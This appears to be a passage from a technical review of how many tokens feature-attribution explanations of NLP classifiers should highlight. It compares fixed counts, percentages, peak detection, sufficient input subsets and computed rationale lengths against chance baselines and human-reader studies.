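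A simple correction shows how far an overlap exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is complete agreement:

corrected overlap = (observed overlap − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

On the news items, the gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, which gives a corrected overlap of about 0.48. On COMPAS, an observed overlap of 61% would have been below chance. In the fraud experiment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees, shared 53% of their top six features. Because there were 111 features to choose from, the corrected overlap is 0.50, slightly higher than on the news items even though the observed overlap is lower.

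The effect of chance depends on the measure. Krishna and colleagues also calculated what share of the top k features two methods put at exactly the same rank. For random rankings of n features, the expected share is 1/n, which is 0.14 for seven features and 0.02 for 44 words. Most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the news items, though a score of 0.09 would still be about four times the chance level. On COMPAS, agreement on ranks fell as k increased, which chance can't explain because the chance level doesn't change with k.

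Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared their results with chance in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*. Their measure gives each token the share of methods that selected it, then averages these shares over all tokens that at least one method selected. With two methods, it runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. If both methods choose k of n tokens at random, the result should be about 1/(2 − k/n). For 16 tokens out of 100, this gives 0.54, which matches the value they got by shuffling random selections 1,000 times. A reader who doesn't know the scale could mistake 0.54 for agreement on half of the tokens.

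The k/n baseline assumes that every token is equally likely to be selected, which is rarely true. In the fraud experiment, LIME included the same feature in 89.7% of its explanations. Two methods that tend to select the same few features in every case will overlap far more than k/n, even if neither responds to the individual case. Any claim of agreement should therefore require overlap above k/n, but such overlap doesn't prove that the two methods have found the same evidence.

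Accuracy with human readers has a similar problem, since 40 words are almost all of a short news item but only about a sixth of an average IMDB review. A percentage keeps the expected overlap constant, because 10% of the tokens gives 0.1 at any length. *ERASER* uses percentages for this reason when it compares datasets, averaging its measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. This range suits an experiment better than a display, because 1% of a 16-token text is less than one token and 50% of a 4,761-token article is about 2,380.

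### A fixed amount of attention and a growing amount of evidence

If a reader can take in about ten marked words, that limit applies to long texts as much as to short ones, which favours a constant count. Kamp and colleagues likewise note that a low k makes explanations easier to digest. But a longer text can contain more evidence, and a constant count leaves out more of it as texts get longer. Kamp and colleagues attribute the assumption that longer texts contain more evidence to Pruthi and colleagues, who marked 10% of each text.

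The annotations in *ERASER* give some idea of how the amount of evidence people mark grows with text length. The number of tokens marked per example can be calculated from the number and average length of the marked passages in the training data. The percentages are averages over individual texts, so they don't exactly match the other two columns.

| Dataset and task | Average length in tokens | Tokens marked | Share marked |
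|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, relating two sentences | 16 | 4 | 27.3% |
| CoS-E, common-sense questions | 28 | 7 | 26.6% |
| MultiRC, questions about a passage | 303 | 50 | 17.4% |
| FEVER, checking claims | 327 | 47 | 20.0% |
| Film reviews | 774 | 67 | 9.4% |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about an article | 3,583 | 110 | 6.6% |
| Evidence Inference, results of clinical trials | 4,761 | 51 | 1.3% |

Neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage fits these figures. Film reviews are about 48 times as long as the e-SNLI texts but have only 17 times as many marked tokens. Among the five datasets with longer texts, length and the number of marked tokens are only weakly related. A 10% cutoff would select 476 tokens from an average article about a clinical trial, nine times as many as people marked.

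The datasets also differ in their tasks, so length is not the only possible cause of these differences. In most of them, annotators marked whole sentences, which inflates the counts. In others, they stopped before marking everything. When medical professionals marked all the evidence in a sample of the trial articles, the number of tokens was about 176, compared with 54 in the ordinary annotations of the validation set. All these figures describe the evidence people found, which may differ from what a classifier uses.

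How much the conflict matters depends on the reader's task. Five of text B's eight cues may be enough to guess the label. Readers looking for errors in the model need to see all eight. Readers predicting the effect of an edit also need all eight, because deleting the five visible cues would leave the other three in place.

One compromise is a percentage with an upper limit, such as 15% of the tokens but never more than ten. This rule would show the three cues in text A, and all eight cues plus two fillers in text B. Above 67 tokens, however, it becomes a fixed count of ten, so it would miss at least half the cues in a text with 20. Even in text B, the ten marked words account for only about 41% of the attribution, and the display should state that share.

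## Cutoffs computed from each text's own scores

The simple rules apply one setting to every text, such as five tokens, 10% of the tokens or twice the mean score. Other methods compute a separate number of tokens for each text, either by looking for peaks in its attribution profile or by removing tokens and measuring how the model's output changes.

### Keeping the peaks

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* borrows from event detection, in which a program looks for spikes in a series of measurements. Here the series is the attribution profile. A token is a peak if its score exceeds the scores of both its neighbours and the text's mean score. The display shows only the peaks, and their number is the text's dynamic k.

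Here is an invented profile for a short sentence:

| a | man | in | a | dark | suit | is | reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The mean is 0.125. *Man* is a peak because it scores 0.13, which is above the mean, and both neighbours score less. *Dark* scores higher than *man* but isn't a peak, because its neighbour *suit* scores 0.24. *Suit* is a peak, and so is *reading* if a missing neighbour counts as lower. The rule therefore shows *man*, *suit* and *reading*, while a fixed count of three shows *reading*, *suit* and *dark*.

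The fixed count has slightly higher coverage, at 75% against 72%, but two of its three words are about the man's clothes and none refers to the man. The argument for peaks is that neighbouring tokens with high scores often belong to the same signal, so one can stand for the others.

Peak detection also avoids one failure of the threshold at twice the mean, which kept only the strongest cue in the 20-token text whose cues scored 0.70, 0.08 and 0.08. All three are above the mean of 0.05, so peak detection keeps them unless two are adjacent. It doesn't help with the 200-token text in which 40 minor words scored 0.011, because most of those words could be peaks too.

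Tiny differences in scores can change which tokens are shown. If *man* scored 0.12 and *reading* 0.36, the mean would stay the same, but *man* would not be shown. LIME and SHAP estimate their scores from samples, so a token this close to the mean could be a peak in one run and not in the next.

A more serious problem is that neighbouring words don't always carry the same information. Suppose a classifier labels "The acting is not good" as negative, and the scores in favour of that label are *the* 0.02, *acting* 0.08, *is* 0.05, *not* 0.35 and *good* 0.50. *Good* is the only peak above the mean of 0.20, so the rule drops *not*, although its score is also well above the mean. The explanation for the negative label then shows only the positive word *good*. Keeping the top two words would have shown "not good". If both words scored 0.425, the rule would drop both, because neither would be higher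 than the other.

Word pieces cause a similar problem. If a program looks for peaks before it combines the pieces of a word, only the higher-scoring of two adjacent strong pieces can count as a peak, so the display may show only a fragment of the word. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation* acknowledges that isolated tokens may not match how people group words into phrases, and suggests extending the method to spans.

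### Whether attribution methods agree on the peaks

The experiment in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation* measured whether different attribution methods select the same tokens. It did not measure whether readers understand a model better when they see the peaks. The measure, agreement@k, has two parts:

relevance of a token = methods that select it / methods compared

agreement@k = sum of the relevances / number of tokens that at least one method selects

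Suppose one method selects *man*, *suit* and *reading*, and another selects *man*, *dark* and *reading*. *Man* and *reading* have a relevance of 1, while *suit* and *dark* have a relevance of 0.5. The agreement is 3/4, or 0.75. The minimum agreement between two methods is 0.5. A dataset's agreement is the average over its texts.

The researchers trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, which average 21 tokens. They compared six attribution methods: LIME, Partition SHAP (a variant of SHAP that scores tokens in groups), plain gradients, integrated gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. Dynamic k averaged 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, compared with the 4 marked by human annotators.

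The table shows how much dynamic k improved average agreement compared with various fixed counts, for the two methods that benefited most.

| Fixed count used for comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

Dynamic k brought no improvement over fixed counts above five. Its small gains over a count of four may be due to chance, because two methods overlap more when they select more tokens. In a text of 21 tokens, two random selections of 7.3 tokens would score about 0.05 higher on this measure than two random selections of 4. If one method selected 7.3 tokens and the other 4.5, the increase would be about 0.02. Both increases are at least as large as the table's gains over a count of four.

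### A higher threshold for peaks

In 2024, Kamp and colleagues tested the rule against chance. They shuffled the scores within each text, found the peaks in the shuffled scores, and measured their agreement with the original peaks. Integrated gradients had an agreement of 0.60 with its own shuffled scores, but only 0.58 to 0.59 with the other five methods. Gradient times input had 0.59 with its own shuffled scores and 0.56 to 0.60 with the other methods. These two methods, which had seemed to benefit from dynamic k, were the ones that failed the test. Agreement was higher when measured on phrases instead of tokens, but integrated gradients still failed.

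Kamp and colleagues then compared 12 thresholds and recommended the mean of the positive scores. In the invented sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the mean of all nine scores is about 0.04, so the original rule shows *but* (+0.10), *acting* (+0.05) and *superb* (+0.50). The mean of the three positive scores is about 0.22, so the revised rule shows only *superb*.

Neither version can show *thin*, because a token that counts against the prediction is a valley in the signed profile. Applying the original rule to absolute scores would show *thin* and *superb*, the same two words as the absolute ranking.

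With the new threshold, each of the six methods selected 3.3 to 4.6 tokens on average, close to the 4 that people marked. Every method agreed with the others at least as much as with its own shuffled scores, but the improvement was modest. Integrated gradients now had an agreement of 0.55 with its shuffled scores and 0.55 to 0.58 with the other methods. Kamp and colleagues narrowed down the thresholds partly by closeness to the human count, so the match with that count is partly a result of the selection.

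How many peaks would a profile have if its scores were in random order? A token inside the text is the highest of three neighbouring tokens a third of the time, and each end token is higher than its only neighbour half the time. Before any threshold, the expected number in a text of n tokens is:

expected peaks = (n − 2)/3 + 2 × 1/2 = (n + 1)/3

Kamp and colleagues' texts averaged 24.4 tokens, which gives about 8.5 peaks. When they set the threshold so low that it removed hardly any peaks, the six methods averaged between 7.4 and 8.5 peaks. Comparing neighbours therefore cuts a text to roughly a third of its tokens almost regardless of the scores, and the threshold is mainly what separates strong signals from weak ones.

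This matters for longer texts. A 200-token review would have about 67 peaks before the threshold is applied. If the revised rule kept the same share of tokens as in the short texts, it would mark 27 to 38 tokens. Dynamic k might then behave much like a percentage and show more words than a reader can use. A few words with very high scores would raise the mean and shorten the list. Both papers tested only sentence pairs from e-SNLI, so they provide no evidence about full-length reviews.

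### Removing tokens and measuring the effect

A cutoff computed from an attribution profile inherits any errors in it. Other methods therefore check the selected tokens against the model's output. They rely on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two measures of faithfulness in *ERASER*. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, define them so that a higher value is better for both:

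sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(selected tokens alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the selected tokens))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts from the full text. Suppose p is 0.90 for the full text, 0.80 for the selected tokens alone and 0.70 for the text without them. Sufficiency is then 0.90 and comprehensiveness is 0.20.

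These values are hard to interpret without knowing what the model predicts from nothing. If an empty input already gets a probability of 0.50, the text adds only 0.40. Chrysostomou and Aletras correct for this with s₀, the sufficiency of an empty input:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (1 − s₀)

In the example, s₀ is 0.60, so normalised sufficiency is 0.75 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.50. The selected tokens alone recover three quarters of the confidence that the text adds, and removing them takes away half of it.

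Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give different cutoffs for the same text. If either *superb* or *brilliant* is enough for the label "positive", showing only *superb* gives perfect sufficiency, so a cutoff based on sufficiency stops at one word. Comprehensiveness is still zero at that point, because removing *superb* leaves *brilliant* to support the same prediction, so a cutoff based on comprehensiveness has to include both words.

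### The smallest set that preserves the prediction

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for the smallest set of tokens that is enough for the model to make the same decision, meaning that its output reaches a threshold τ, such as a probability of 0.7 for the predicted class. They call this set a sufficient input subset.

Trying every subset is impossible for all but the shortest texts, so they use a search that works backwards:

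1. Mask each remaining token in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the output least.
2. Repeat until every token is masked, recording the order.
3. Starting from an empty text, restore the tokens in reverse order until the output reaches τ. The restored tokens are the first sufficient set.
4. Mask that set in the original text and search the remaining tokens for another one. Stop when the remaining tokens no longer reach τ.

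The number of tokens depends on the model's output, so k can differ for every text. The search may not find the smallest possible set, but it guarantees that each token in the set is needed. It has to mask the whole text before restoring any tokens, because the output can fall below τ and then rise above it again as the search masks more tokens. Stopping the first time the output falls below τ could return a set that is much too large.

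For the invented sentence, suppose again that the classifier answers "positive" whenever the scores add up to more than zero. The search masks *thin* first, since removing it raises the sum, and *superb* last. *Superb* alone is enough for "positive", and the other words add up to −0.15, so the search returns one set, which contains only *superb*. In a model that only adds up scores, a minimal set never includes a word that counts against the prediction.

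The method handles redundant words better than deletion scores do. For a review in which either *superb* or *brilliant* is enough, it returns two separate sets with one word each. A display could present the sets as alternatives, so readers would know that deleting one word won't change the label.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on a recurrent neural network that predicted aroma ratings from written beer reviews. They also ranked each review's words with three attribution methods and added words from the top of each ranking until the output reached the same threshold.

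| Source of the ranking | Median share of the review needed | Largest share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backward search | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

The backward search found the smallest sufficient sets, as expected, since it was built to do that. The last column shows that with rankings from LIME and integrated gradients, at least one review needed most of its words before the model gave the same verdict, even though half of the reviews needed less than 8%. No fixed percentage could suit both kinds of review. The backward search does better because it tests words in combination, while the other rankings score the words once without testing them together.

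The method returns no sufficient set when the model reaches the same decision with every token masked, because no particular part of the text explains a default answer. An empty result may be accurate, but a system built on this method would need something else to show for such texts.

### A separate length for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras compute the cutoff from comprehensiveness instead. Their method takes the scores from any attribution method and an upper limit N. For each k from 1 to N, it masks the top k tokens and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution is from the one for the full text. The k with the largest divergence becomes the length of the rationale.

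The method chooses the maximum length, N, unless masking further tokens partly reverses the change, which can happen if those tokens counted against the prediction.

The table compares fixed-length rationales with computed-length ones on the four datasets used in the experiments. The results for each dataset come from the attribution method that did best there with fixed-length rationales. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are normalised, and each cell gives the fixed-length value first.

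| Dataset | Average words | Length | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film review sentences | 18 | 20% → 16% | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.52 |
| AG News | 36 | 20% → 16% | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.27 |
| MultiRC, questions about a passage | 305 | 20% → 15% | 0.12 → 0.11 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Evidence Inference, abstracts of clinical trials | 363 | 10% → 7% | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.80 → 0.82 |

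The computed rationales were shorter and less sufficient on every dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute the lower sufficiency to the shorter length. The computed rationales were more comprehensive only for the two kinds of long text. The method shortens the rationale for a trial abstract by about 11 words out of 36, which would make a display noticeably easier to read, but it shortens the rationale for a film review sentence by less than one word.

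The lack of improvement on short texts is odd, because the fixed length is one of the candidates and the chosen rationale should therefore change the output at least as much as the fixed-length one. The reason may be that the divergence counts changes in either direction, whereas comprehensiveness counts only a loss of confidence in the original prediction.

On average, the computed lengths were 70% to 80% of the maximum, N, so the designer's choice of N still largely determines how many words readers see. In one example, a fixed length of 20% selected only *incredibly* from "It's just incredibly dull". When the limit was raised to 40% and the system could also choose among attribution methods, it selected "incredibly dull".

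Choosing the attribution method for each text made more difference than choosing the length. When Chrysostomou and Aletras fixed the length but let the system pick the best of six attribution methods for each text, comprehensiveness rose from 0.42 to 0.59 on MultiRC and from 0.28 to 0.41 on AG News. In Nguyen's experiment with 10 and 20 highlighted words, changing the source of the words also affected readers far more than changing their number.

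Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test their rationales on people, arguing that human experiments measure plausibility, while they were interested in faithfulness. That is reasonable for evaluating the method, but it leaves open whether readers could predict the model's output better from the 25 words the method selects in an abstract than from the usual 36.

### Enough for the model but not for a reader

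A set of words can preserve a model's prediction without giving a person any reason to expect it. Among the reviews for which Carter and colleagues' models predicted a bad aroma, the single word *not* was a sufficient set 247 times and *faint* 82 times. Someone who sees only *not* can't tell what the reviewer denied. Either word of "not good" can be lost, because peak detection may keep only *good* and a search for the smallest sufficient set may keep only *not*.

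People had marked the sentences that described the aroma in some of these reviews, but those sentences alone often weren't enough for the model to reproduce its original prediction. In one case, the predicted rating fell from 0.93 to about 0.62 when the model received only the marked sentences.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) ran the clearest test with human readers in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still answered correctly from the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

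The researchers then showed crowdworkers either the full or the reduced version of 200 inputs per task, all of which the model had handled correctly. The workers also saw the complete accompanying passage, sentence or picture.

| Task | Accuracy with the full input | Accuracy with the reduced input |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD, F1 score) | 81 | 32 |
| Sentence pairs, "entailment" | 76% | 28% |
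| Sentence pairs, "neutral" | 55% | 53% |
| Sentence pairs, "contradiction" | 76% | 61% |
| Questions about pictures | 76% | 41% |

The model gave the same answers for both versions. Other workers had to choose between the reduced input and one of equal length made by deleting words at random, and they were split almost evenly. These people were answering the questions themselves, not predicting a model, but since the model had been right every time, predicting its output from the remaining words would have required the same information.

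Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. A model learns from complete sentences, and ordinary training doesn't teach it to be unsure about a fragment such as "did", so its confident answer isn't good evidence that the fragment was what mattered in the full question. In another example, the first word removed was *Broncos*, from a question about where that team practised. People could no longer tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence barely changed.

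When the researchers trained the models to be less certain about such fragments, the average reduced question in SQuAD grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, while accuracy on full questions stayed about the same. So the number of words that "suffice" can double just because a model treats incomplete text differently. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found the same weakness in image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. The classifiers made confident predictions on pictures with 95% of the image masked, where people could see nothing meaningful in what was left.

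Developers could also exploit this weakness on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a component that detects whether the input is a full text or a fragment, and changed the classifier's output on fragments. On Evidence Inference, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. A cutoff that maximises comprehensiveness would be meaningless for such a model.

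Cutoffs based on the model's output are still useful for a developer who wants to know which cues can trigger a decision. For that developer, the word *not* is useful because it shows that the model may ignore what follows. For other readers, it is better to start with a sufficient set and add enough context to make each word understandable. LimitedInk's predictor also uses only the rationale, yet its 10% rationales helped people no more than random passages did.

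### Longer texts and newer models

The computation these methods need grows with text length at very different rates. Peak detection needs only the scores. For a document of 10,000 tokens, the backward search would need about 50 million evaluations of the model to find its first sufficient set. Chrysostomou and Aletras reduce the number of evaluations in their own method by masking another 2% of the tokens at each step instead of one token. With a limit of 20%, that takes ten evaluations at any length, but in this document the possible cutoffs would be 200 tokens apart. Scoring the paragraphs first and then computing a cutoff only within the best ones would take less computation and be more precise, though it could miss evidence elsewhere.

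Recent work on language models still uses ranked lists. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) tests whether highlights show if a model took its answer from the documents in its prompt or from what it learned in training. One of its measures is how well someone can simulate the model's use of those documents from the top-k tokens. The paper justifies the top-k format with the familiar argument that people focus on a few causes.

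*ADAG* (2026) compares a fixed rank with a more flexible threshold for a different kind of explanation, in which a language model reads example texts with highlighted tokens and describes what they have in common. The fixed-rank version highlights every token that scores at least as high as the k-th highest score in the whole dataset. The percentile version uses the highest percentile from a list that still highlights at least k different strings. Among values of k from 1 to 16, the percentile version with k = 1 gave the best descriptions.

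This gives some support for letting the scores determine how much to highlight. But the threshold in *ADAG* adapts to a collection of examples rather than a single long text, and a simulator, not a person, judged the descriptions. Generating 20 descriptions instead of 5 also brought substantial gains, but there is no equivalent option when a reader needs one explanation of one prediction.
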